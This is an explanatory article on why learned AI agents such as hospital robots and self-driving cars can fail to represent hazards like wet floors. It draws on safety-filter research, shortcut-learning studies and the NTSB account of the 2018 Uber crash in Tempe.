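# Hazards missing from an AI agent's learned representation

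## What does it mean for a hazard to be missing?

An AI agent that learns from data, such as a delivery robot or a self-driving car, condenses its sensor readings into internal features and uses them to choose its actions. The agent learns these features in training, so they depend on the training data. If a danger never appeared in that data, the features may not distinguish situations with that danger from harmless ones, and the agent then acts the same way in both. The problem belongs partly to machine learning, where researchers study what learned features keep and lose, and partly to safety engineering, which has methods for listing dangers before a machine goes into use.

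*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a safety engineering guide to one method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. A loss is any outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, from a death to a failed mission. Two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation are in a hazardous state even if they never collide. Under this definition, brake failure is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. Discussions of learned agents can use the word a little more loosely, for any condition of a system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. The hazard variable is then the quantity that separates a dangerous situation from a safe one, such as whether a floor is wet, how hot a pan is, or whether a bottle is full.

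### From sensors to actions

The standard terms for what happens inside such an agent come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and reward. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the state of the world, which the agent rarely has in full, from the observation, which is a partial and possibly noisy summary from its sensors. A learned function called the encoder turns the observation (or the last several observations) into a short list of numbers, called the representation or the latent. The policy is the rule that picks an action based on the representation.

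Encoders are designed to discard information. Echchahed and Castro's survey gives the example of a self-driving car in a busy city, where the speeds of other vehicles and the state of the traffic lights matter for driving, but the colour of the buildings and the species of the roadside trees do not. A representation with too much information slows learning, and one with too little prevents the agent from finding the best policy. A good encoder therefore keeps only what is relevant, which in practice means relevant to the task as the training data present it. The survey lists changed weather among the variations that a good representation should help an agent cope with. This is sensible for recognising a junction in the rain, but less so for judging how long the car will take to stop.

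Many agents also have a world model, a learned model that predicts how the representation will change after an action. An agent can use these predictions to test actions before carrying them out. Some agents also have a safety filter, a component between the policy and the motors. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes filters as detecting and modifying candidate actions that could lead to a violation later. Considering later violations is important because an action that breaks no rule now can still put the system in a position from which no action avoids an accident.

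### Two designs for representing danger

A filter or a cautious policy needs a safety representation to judge danger, which is either part of the agent's representation or a separate model alongside it.

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) built a safety representation from the agent's own past. Their "steps-to-cost" model takes the agent's current state and, for each number of steps up to a fixed horizon, gives the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state in exactly that many steps. On a small grid-world island surrounded by water, the model puts most of the probability at one step for a square next to the shore and at three steps for a square further inland. To create the training labels, the method goes back over each finished episode and marks every state with the number of actions that were left before the failure. If the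 episode had no failure, every state in it gets the full horizon as its label, which amounts to "safe". The policy then receives the model's output as extra input alongside its ordinary features. In a simulated task in which a robot hand must turn a pen without dropping it, a standard algorithm for safe learning failed about 6,700 times during training. With the safety representation added, it failed about 4,800 times and also did better at the task.

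Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, put the judgement of danger on top of a world model. They train a classifier ℓ on the world model's features z, using observations that carry the label safe or unsafe, so that ℓ(z) comes out negative for a failure. A spill can become unavoidable well before anything is visible, so they go on to compute a value for every latent state:

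V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

z′ is the next latent state that the world model predicts. If the world model is random, the full version averages over its predictions. The value is the worst safety score along the best available course of action. If it is negative, the world model predicts that the agent will fail whatever it does. The filter uses the world model to simulate each proposed action one step ahead, allows the action if the value stays above a small threshold, and otherwise substitutes the action that best preserves safety.

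One experiment tested the filter on a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 deliberate demonstrations of spilling, and people labelled the failures by hand. One of the policies tested had learned from a human who lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. Without the seal, the policy spilled sweets in about 73% of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in about 26%.

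The sealed bag is a small example of a missing hazard. The demonstrations gave the policy no reason to treat that grip as dangerous, because the grip was safe while the bag was sealed. The filter could help only because its own data included spills. Nakamura and colleagues explain that the filter protects against outcomes its world model can predict, so the world model needs some unsafe data. The steps-to-cost model depends on recorded failures more plainly, since an episode without a failure teaches it that every state along the way was safe. Both designs learn danger from recorded failures, so neither has a label for a kind of failure that nobody recorded.

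### A robot that has met only dry floors

Suppose a robot that carries medicines along hospital corridors was trained only on dry floors. It drives at 1.5 m/s. A vehicle with speed v that slows at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). On a dry floor the robot brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 0.56 m to stop. On a wet floor it brakes at only 0.6 m/s² and needs 1.88 m.

If a person is 1 m ahead when the robot starts to brake, the robot stops 44 cm short of them on the dry floor. On the wet floor, it hits them at about 1 m/s. The water accounts for the whole difference, because the robot brakes at the same point and sends the same command to the wheels in both cases.

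The figures are illustrative, but braking distance does depend on speed and friction. MiR, which makes mobile robots for factories and hospitals, tells installers in *Test braking distance* that doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, and that lower friction between wheels and floor also lengthens it. In a companion guide, *Evaluate environment*, MiR requires a clean, dry floor with a friction coefficient between 0.60 and 0.80, and declines to guarantee the robot's stability on any other floor. A dry floor is therefore an operating assumption, and MiR has written it down where a cleaner or site manager could in principle read it. A policy that learns on dry floors takes on the same assumption without anyone writing it down.

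A safety filter trained on data from the same corridors would approve the late braking. Every such approach in its data ended safely, and its world model, trained only on dry floors, would predict a stop after 0.56 m.

In Leveson and Thomas's terms, the hazard is that the robot is moving too fast to stop before reaching a person, and the wet floor is one of several possible causes. The robot may well have learned about other causes, such as a heavy load, but it lacks one hazard variable, wetness. It can lack that variable in three ways.

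A hazard is **unsensed** when the sensors do not capture the relevant variable, for example because the camera points at head height and the laser scanner measures only distances. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an experiment in which a real robot arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax passed 72 °C. With a filter that used only a colour camera, the robot failed to lift the pan in time in 85% of trials. With a filter that also used an infrared camera, it succeeded in all 20 trials. Melting wax alters the colour image somewhat, so "unsensed" can be a matter of degree.

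A hazard is **unencoded** when the observation contains the relevant variable but the encoder drops it. The hospital robot's camera records the shine of a wet floor, but shine never helped the encoder predict anything during training, and the representation holds no trace of it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, found a clear example in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball past a block that is visible in the camera images and sits in a different place each time. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, chosen so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A filter on the world model's representation told the two scenes apart in none of the pairs. A filter on a separate encoder, which read the same images but learned from safety labels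 alone, got 86% of the pairs right.

A hazard variable can be **unused**, meaning that the representation contains it but the decision rule ignores it. For example, the hospital robot's features may register shine because shiny patches help it locate itself, while its braking rule gives shine no weight. In the training corridors, shine came from polish and ceiling lamps and never changed the stopping distance.

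The robot hits the person in all three cases, so they look alike from the outside, but they need different repairs. If the variable is unsensed, the robot needs another sensor or some other source of information about the floor. If it is sensed but not encoded, a different encoder on the same camera will do. If it is encoded but not used, retraining the rule that reads the features is enough.

### Why no later check can recover the difference

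When a variable is not sensed or not encoded, different real situations can map to the same point in the representation. These situations are called aliased states, and some papers call the set of all states that share a point a fiber. The maze paper gives a short proof that no monitor placed after the encoder, however good, can tell which aliased states are dangerous.

Let g be the sensors and E the encoder, so that the agent represents a real situation x as E(g(x)). Suppose the dry corridor x and the wet corridor x′ have the same representation z. Any rule r that accepts or refuses an action u based only on z and u then returns the same answer, r(z, u), in both corridors. If u is safe in one corridor and harmful in the other, that answer is wrong in at least one of them.

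This holds for any r, including a large neural network or a formally verified controller, and more training does not help as long as the encoder stays fixed. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian also separate the unsensed case from the unencoded one. If the sensors give the same reading in both corridors, so that g(x) = g(x′), then every encoder gives the same representation for both. A second encoder can therefore recover what the first one dropped, but not what the sensors failed to record. The proof does not apply to the unused case, because there the two corridors have different representations and a better rule could tell them apart.

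The errors that aliasing causes can be counted. Suppose the robot's representation maps 100 situations to the same point, all with a person 1 m ahead, and that the floor is dry in 90 of them and wet in 10. A filter that always accepts the braking plan misses all 10 hazards, and one that always refuses it blocks 90 safe actions. Deciding by coin toss gives an average of 5 misses and 45 needless refusals. In the maze experiment, the filter on the world model's representation refused both scenes in 484 of the 600 pairs, blocking a safe push each time, and accepted both in the other 116, letting a collision through each time. The paper then uses this kind of count to build a measure for comparing representations.

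Aliasing is harmless when the situations that share a point are equally safe. Two corridors that differ only in paint colour can safely share one. Even the wet and dry floors could if the robot drove more slowly. At 1 m/s it would stop in 0.83 m on the wet floor, so braking 1 m from a person would be acceptable on both. Aliasing becomes harmful at a blind spot, which is a state in the agent's representation where the chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that share it.

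Hand-written software can have the same fault. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow the plane after touchdown, unless it determined that the plane was on the ground. It inferred this partly from the weight on the wheels and how fast they turned. On a very wet runway, the wheels skimmed over the water and these conditions were not met. The software's inputs did not distinguish the landed plane from one in the air, so the pilots could not engage the reversers. The plane overran the runway and hit a low hill, even though no component had failed.

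A memory of past observations can sometimes reveal a missing hazard. A robot that brakes on a wet floor slips, and if its features include wheel slip, it can then tell the wet run from the dry one. For the hospital robot this is too late, because it slips only once it starts braking, 1 m from the person, and on a wet floor it needed to start at 1.88 m. In some systems the hidden variable never affects the representation at all. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the example of a pole balanced on a cart, with a representation that holds only the pole's angle and how fast it is changing. The danger is running off the track, which ends 2 m either side of the centre. Two runs start with the pole at the same angle, one with the cart at rest in the middle and the other with it 1.5 m out and moving. The controller responds only to the pole, which moves the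 same way in both runs, so the whole history of the representation is identical too. Yet the second cart leaves the track after 1.8 seconds, while the first leaves after 9.0 seconds, over the opposite end.

An agent may be unable to detect a hazard that is missing from its learned representation. One proof uses a system with two possible runs, one that stays safe forever and one that becomes arbitrarily unsafe, which no function of the past representations and actions can distinguish. The world model's predictions are exactly right in both runs, so checking for prediction errors doesn't help. The proof requires the hazard variable to be completely hidden from the representation. If the representation contains a little information about the variable, recovering it becomes an estimation problem, and how hard that gets as the information shrinks is an open question.

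### An uncertain value and an absent variable

An agent that doesn't know whether a particular floor is wet is in a different position from one that has no variable for wetness. An engineer who designs a braking controller by hand includes friction in the equations. Its value on a given morning may be unknown, but the controller can use a range of possible values and brake early enough for the worst case. Kim and colleagues call this situation "known unknowns". The designer has fixed the list of variables, and a method such as the Kalman filter tracks the uncertainty in each one by updating an estimate and its margin of error with each new measurement.

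The variables in a learned representation come from the data rather than a preset list, so a quantity that the observations never revealed may be missing entirely. Kim and colleagues call such quantities "unknown unknowns". If wetness is missing, for example, the agent cannot assign it a high uncertainty, because the representation has no variable for it.

An agent that has a variable for wetness, and knows that roughly one floor in ten is wet, can weigh 10 collisions against 90 needless stops across the 100 corridors. If a collision is more than nine times as bad as a needless stop, the agent should always refuse to brake late, even though it cannot tell which floors are wet. The robot from the dry corridors has the same camera and the same features, but its data contains 100 dry floors and no wet ones, so late braking appears safe.

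A model can miss a hazard even when its training data includes it. Kim and colleagues also had a robot arm pour from an opaque bottle that was sometimes full of rice and sometimes empty. Half of the 650 training recordings used an empty bottle, so the data covered both cases. A colour camera could recognise a spill once it had happened, but it could not show whether the bottle contained rice beforehand. The model's predictions should have reflected that uncertainty, but in tests with a full bottle, the camera-only world model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that went on to cause one. With a touch sensor on the gripper as well, it made that mistake for only one such movement.

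## Why does training leave safety features out?

The camera in the rice experiment could not see inside the bottle, so a model trained only on its images could not have learned whether the bottle was full. In many other cases, the sensors record a hazard variable but the trained agent still does not represent it. The variable may never have changed in the training data, a feature that was easier to learn may have predicted the right answer just as well, or the training objective may not have depended on the hazard variable.

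### The variable never varied

A common way to reason about what an encoder keeps is the information bottleneck, a theory that treats learning as a trade-off between describing the observation briefly and predicting the target well. An ideal encoder under this theory minimises the loss

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

Here x is the observation, z is the representation, and y is the target, which the network has to predict. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The objective penalizes the first term, which measures how much of the observation the representation retains, and rewards the second, which measures how much the representation reveals about the target. The constant β sets the relative weight of the two terms.

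Suppose the hospital robot is learning when to brake. A person is close in half of the training images, and the robot should brake in exactly those images, so the target carries one bit. An encoder that records only whether a person is close retains that one bit, and its loss is 1 − β. A second encoder also records whether the floor shines, which is true in half of the images and has nothing to do with when to brake. This encoder retains two bits, only one of them useful, so its loss is 2 − β, which is one bit higher for any value of β.

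In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result for networks whose training data all come from one domain, such as chest X-rays or satellite images. They split each observation into class features, which determine the target, and domain features, which identify the domain, and they assume that the two are independent. A representation z is sufficient if it retains everything that the observation x reveals about the target y, or I(x; y | z) = 0. It is minimal if it can also be computed from every other sufficient representation, so that it holds no unnecessary information.

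All sufficient representations contain the same amount of information about the target, so the second term of the loss is equal for all of them and only the first term differs. The sufficient representation with the lowest loss has exactly as many bits as the target, so it is a relabelling of the target. Within one domain, the target depends only on the class features, so a relabelling of it contains nothing about the domain features. Yang and colleagues call this domain feature collapse. In their example, a network classifies Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur without using his colour.

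For the hospital robot, "dry" is the domain and shine is a domain feature. Shine varied in training without affecting the right answer, so the ideal encoder drops it, even though shine in the camera image could have revealed a wet floor. Wetness never varied in training. A constant has no uncertainty, so its mutual information with anything else is zero and it appears in neither term of the loss. The training loss is therefore the same whether or not the encoder would respond to a puddle.

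The theorem describes an ideal encoder, and Yang and colleagues accept that real networks may not compress fully. They extend the argument with Fano's inequality, a standard result that converts low mutual information into a minimum error rate. For example, if wet and dry floors are equally common and the features carry only 0.1 bits of information about whether a floor is wet, any method that relies on those features alone will misjudge at least about 32% of floors, compared with 50% for guessing.

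### An easier feature was enough

An agent can learn to make decisions without using a hazard variable, even if the hazard varies in training. Suppose that some of the robot's training corridors were wet, and that the cleaners always put out a yellow sign. Slowing down at the signs then always works, as does slowing down on floors that look wet, but the signs are much easier to recognise. A network that relies only on the signs makes no mistakes in training, but it drives too fast over a spill that nobody has marked.

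Standard training tends to find simple functions, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Many researchers saw it as a strength, because it helps explain why large networks do well on new data instead of merely memorising their training data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how extreme this bias can be. They built artificial datasets with two classes and 50 features, any one of which was enough to identify the class. One feature was simple, because a single threshold separated the classes. In each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so a network needed four thresholds to separate them.

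Shah and colleagues used a randomisation test to find out which features a trained network relied on. The test shuffles a feature's values across examples, which destroys its relation to the class but leaves its overall distribution unchanged. If performance drops to chance, the network depended on that feature, and if performance stays the same, the network ignored it. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex features together had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. When the simple feature was removed, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones from the same amount of data and reached 100% accuracy, so the original networks had enough capacity and data to learn them.

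The same pattern appeared in images that put a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. In another artificial dataset, a network could reach at most 95% accuracy using the simple feature, but 100% using any one of the complex features. The networks again relied on the simple feature and reached about 95%.

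Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished two properties that affect whether a network uses a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. They generated data with two features and varied these properties separately. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the gap in availability was large enough, the networks relied more on that feature even if it was less predictive. Linear networks showed little of this bias, but networks with just one hidden layer of nonlinear units showed it, and deeper networks showed more.

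In images, a feature's availability can depend on its size. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both hinted at the class. When the circle was large enough relative to the square, the network relied on the circle even though the square's colour predicted the class better. A thin film of water has low availability because it changes the image only faintly, and it matters on so few runs that ignoring it barely lowers average accuracy.

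The two properties also influence each other. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose as its correlation with the right answer rose. Early in training, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a network quickly fits a frequent and strong spurious feature and tends to ignore the feature that determines the answer. In the hospital, once the network slows down at every yellow sign, it has few errors left from which to learn about shine.

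Newer architectures also have the bias. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with plain multilayer networks. The label depended on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contained an odd or even number of ones, which becomes harder to learn as the number of bits grows. Transformers coped better with noise but struggled to learn complex features that predicted the label well, even with a lot of data. The plain networks improved steadily with more data. The comparison is rough because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

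### When a feature pays for itself

These experiments show that networks often settle for an easy feature, but not how much data it takes before they learn a harder one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer this by treating training as a form of file compression. To send someone the labels of a dataset in as few bits as possible, the sender can first transmit a model that predicts the labels and then the information needed to correct its predictions. For a model p and a dataset of N examples,

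total cost = L(p) + N × (average number of bits per label, given p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model. It stays fixed as the dataset grows, while the number of bits needed to encode the labels increases. A simple model takes few bits to describe but predicts less well, so it gives the shortest total description when there are few examples. A more complex and more accurate model gives a shorter total once the dataset is large enough.

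Suppose that a wetness feature adds 200 bits to the robot's model and saves half a bit each time the robot approaches a person on a wet floor. (A model saves half a bit by raising the probability it assigns to the actual outcome from 50% to 71%.) The savings equal the added 200 bits after 400 such approaches. If one approach in a thousand is on a wet floor, that takes 400,000 approaches in total. If none is, the feature adds 200 bits and saves none, however large the dataset becomes.

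The more strongly a hazard affects the outcome, the fewer examples it takes before representing it saves more bits than it uses. Suppose one approach in 100 is on a wet floor, and the robot always fails to stop in time on wet floors and always succeeds on dry ones. A model without wetness can at best predict a 1% chance of failure on every approach, and encoding the outcomes then takes about 0.08 bits per approach on average. A model with wetness saves all of those bits, so it makes up for the 200 bits used to represent wetness after about 2,500 approaches, about 25 of them on wet floors. A few dozen examples of a hazard can therefore make a large difference, if they are clear and the model has to predict their outcome.

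Marty and colleagues tested the account on images of handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as smaller or greater than five. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and its shape was the reliable one. The researchers calculated the dataset size at which networks should switch from colour to shape, then trained networks on datasets of many sizes to see when they did. Across all the variations they tried, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump.

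More data did not always lead to better features. In another version of the task, small watermarks showed which source an image came from, which improved the networks' predictions. The networks needed more data to learn the watermarks than the shapes, but with enough data they relied on the watermarks instead, even though these may not help with images from a new source. By the same reasoning, a robot that records millions of runs in the same dry corridors may learn the peculiarities of each corridor and still learn nothing about wet floors.

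### The objective did not depend on it

The experiments so far involve classifiers, whose target is a label. An agent's encoder often has another target, such as future reward or the agent's own next representation. Yang and colleagues note that y in their loss can stand for any objective or task, so the bottleneck argument also applies to agents, and the ideal encoder drops whatever does not help with its target.

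Suppose the hospital robot now carries vaccines that spoil above 8 °C. It earns one point for each box it delivers, whether or not the vaccines are still usable. Temperature is a hazard variable here. A thermometer in the robot's tray records it, it varied a lot in training, and no easier feature stands in for it, but it has no effect on the reward.

Bisimulation is a well-known rule for deciding which states an agent can treat as the same. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both, and leads with the same probabilities to next states that are themselves bisimilar. A version for learned encoders turns the rule into a distance between states s and t:

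d(s, t) = max over actions a of { |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ W }

Here r is the reward, W is the distance between the two probability distributions over next states, measured using d itself, and γ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to later differences. Training then arranges the representations so that the distances between them match d.

If two states of the robot differ only in the temperature of the tray, every action earns the same reward in both and leads to next states that also differ only in temperature. The distance between the two states is zero, so a perfect encoder maps them to the same point. A penalty for spoiled vaccines would separate them, but a designer would add one only if they had thought of spoilage.

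Training can leave out wet floors because of the data as well as the reward. If the reward penalises collisions, a wet corridor and a dry corridor, each with a person ahead, are not bisimilar, because braking late leads to different results. The bisimulation rule would therefore keep wetness in principle, but the agent estimates rewards and transitions from its data, and data from dry corridors doesn't contain this difference.

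Value equivalence is a looser requirement, which applies to world models. Planning methods repeatedly calculate the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

r + γ × (expected value of the next state)

A world model is value-equivalent if it gives the correct result of this calculation for a chosen set of policies and value functions. It does not have to predict anything else about the next state. Two situations can share a representation if they have the same reward and expected value, even if different things happen in them. If the reward covers only deliveries, the model can correctly predict that a box will arrive on time but leave out whether the robot will brush against a patient on the way.

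Other world models learn by predicting their own next representation. An encoder that gives the same output for every observation would make this prediction perfect, so designers add a further requirement, for example that the features also predict the reward or differ enough between observations. Even so, a variable that affects none of the other features, such as the tray's temperature, can disappear from the representation without making the rest harder to predict. A model that has to reconstruct the whole camera image retains more, but leaving out a small object adds little to its error because the object covers few pixels.

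In the maze experiment by Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, an encoder trained on safety labels could usually separate scenes that were hard to tell apart from the world model's features, which suggests that the training target can matter a lot.

### How much do real networks discard?

Taken literally, the bottleneck argument implies that a trained network keeps only information about its target. Yang and colleagues' evidence for this is indirect. They measured how well detectors recognised images from other domains, and they acknowledge that a detector may do badly even when the features contain the information it needs.

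One sign of full compression would be neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge to a single point. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that this does not seem to occur within the usual length of training on four standard benchmarks. Examples of the same class therefore still differ in their features, and those differences could include information about a neglected variable.

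Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks often learn the relevant features even when they rely on misleading ones. One test used Waterbirds, a dataset of composite images that place land birds and water birds in front of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. After ordinary training, a network classified 98.1% of birds correctly on average, but only 74.9% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The researchers then froze every layer except the last, which weighs the features to produce an answer, and retrained that layer on a small set with equal numbers of each combination. Accuracy in the worst combination rose to 92.9%. The network already had good features for the birds, but its last layer had given too much weight to the background.

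The network learned the bird features even when the background matched the bird in every training image. It got only 38.4% right on its worst combination of bird and background. The same network got 94% right when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

These networks had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without this pretraining, ordinary training on the roughly 4,800 Waterbirds images gave 6.9% accuracy in the worst combination, and retraining the last layer raised it only to 53.9%. On CelebA, a much larger dataset of faces, retraining the last layer gave 85.0% without pretraining. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that architecture and pretraining strongly affect the quality of the features. They also found that ordinary training produced features about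 as good as those from methods designed to resist spurious features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that the retrained networks could still depend on spurious features.

A neglected variable may also be present in one layer and missing from a later one. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained simple classifiers on different layers of frozen networks and tested them on images unlike the training data. For ResNets on coloured digits, the best intermediate layer gave an accuracy 16.8 percentage points higher than the final features did. For vision transformers, the differences were about one point or less. A safety filter that reads the final features may therefore lack a hazard variable that a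 slightly earlier layer still encodes.

The type of bird was the right answer in every training image, so learning about birds improved the network's predictions even though the background was easier to learn. The missing hazard, wetness, by contrast, predicted nothing in the robot's dry corridors. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a situation closer to the robot's by training networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The upper half was a handwritten zero or one. The lower half, which determined the label, showed another digit, an item of clothing, or a photograph of a car or truck.

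When the upper digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could identify the lower half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the upper digit always matched, this still worked for digits and clothing but not for photographs. The researchers also trained a network on the upper digit alone, then fitted a new last layer using complete images. This network identified the lower digits with 92.5% accuracy and the clothing with 92.1%, but the cars and trucks with only 61.4%, where guessing would give 50%. When the upper digit had always matched, a network that had seen the lower half throughout training did no better than this one on clothing or photographs.

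Features learned for one purpose can also contain information about another variable, apparently when the new images resemble the old ones. Features that distinguish a zero from a one also help distinguish a seven from a nine, or a coat from a dress, but are little use for telling cars from trucks. Likewise, whether the robot's features would represent a wet floor depends on whether anything similar mattered in training.

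The cause of a gap is therefore a clue to its type. If an easier feature displaced the hazard variable but sometimes failed in training, the agent probably encodes the variable but doesn't use it. If the easier feature never failed, or the hazard never occurred, the variable may be missing altogether, and only a test of the features can show whether it is. The last-layer studies are weaker evidence about agents that learn from reward or from their own predictions, because they all used classifiers.

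Even when a model already represents a variable but doesn't use it, developers need the right data to fix the problem. Hill and colleagues found that retraining the last layer brought no improvement when the new data had the same mix of groups as the original training data, but helped when the new data was better balanced, with more examples of the rare combinations. The robot's developers would need recordings of wet floors and of how far the robot slid on them to make use of any trace of wetness in its features, and they could get neither from the dry corridors.

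## What does the agent do when it meets the hazard?

When a robot trained only on dry floors reaches a wet one, its learned features don't represent the change. It has no specific response to the hazard, so its behaviour depends on what else it has learned. Often it carries on as before. If its objective rewards something that trades off against the missing variable, pursuing that objective can make the danger worse. The robot may also detect that something has gone wrong and respond with a recovery action that is usually safe but harmful in this case.

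### Carrying on as normal

*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) gives the example of a simulated agent that crosses an 8×8 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, where some of the cells in between are unsafe. At each step the agent can stay put or choose a neighbouring cell, but 20% of the time it moves at random. Nobody tells the agent which cells are good or bad. It uses apprenticeship learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations and then looks for a policy that does well by that reward.

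The expert's own policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, but all 10,000 demonstrations reached the goal without entering one. That could not happen by luck, so the demonstrations must have been selected from the policy's successful runs. Real training data often has the same bias. Zhou and Li point out that human experts tend to demonstrate successes rather than failures, because a failure could wreck the vehicle.

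The agent inferred a high reward around the goal and little difference in reward between the unsafe cells and their neighbours. Its policy had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, more than three times the expert's chance. The demonstrated routes avoided those cells, but there are many reasons a route might not pass through a cell, and the method found a reward that fitted the demonstrations without treating the cells as bad.

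In this experiment, the agent's features contained enough information to identify the hazard, but the agent did not use it. The features described each cell by its closeness to the two best and two worst cells. Zhou and Li showed this by adding a model checker, which calculates the exact probability of reaching an unsafe cell. Whenever a policy exceeded the permitted risk, the checker produced example paths into unsafe cells, and the agent learned to avoid them. With a limit of 20%, the new policy had a 19.0% chance of entering an unsafe cell, and with a limit of 5% it had a 4.2% chance. The repair worked because someone had specified for the checker which cells were unsafe.

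### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, supervised by a human operator behind the wheel. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

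Uber's software sorted the objects it detected into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It predicted each object's path from the object's previous positions and a goal typical of its class. The goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was usually to continue along that lane.

The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could predict the person's path from their speed, but only while it classed them as a pedestrian. It assumed that an object classed as "other" was stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions and treated it as new.

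The woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The car's records show how the software interpreted her:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
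| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software never predicted that the woman would keep walking across the road. The sensors had recorded her changing position, but the software discarded that history each time it reclassified her. The planner therefore could not distinguish a woman walking towards the car's lane from a stationary object beside it. Because these two states were aliased, the car continued at about 44 mph.

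Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car at that speed needs about 42 m to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds without braking. To stop in time, the software therefore had to predict correctly more than 2.1 seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it still predicted that a bicycle would travel along the next lane.

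The car's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a full second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If a collision was still unavoidable after the delay, the software sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

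Engineers designed most of these omissions by writing rules that assigned the pedestrian no goal, treated unknown objects as stationary, erased her history and delayed the brakes. The unstable classification is the fault most likely to have been learned. The NTSB linked it in one passage to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers, and in another to the difficulty of identifying objects, but did not trace it to a gap in the training data. The accident is therefore good evidence of what a vehicle does when its model of the world lacks a hazard, but much weaker evidence of how training produces such a gap.

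The hazard was well known inside the company. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves, and Uber's training course prepared them for this. The test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet Uber's self-driving division, with over 1,000 employees, had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. The NTSB concluded that the division had not adequately managed the risk from the kinds of limitation its software was known to have, including its failure to predict the path of someone crossing away from a crosswalk.

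The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference.

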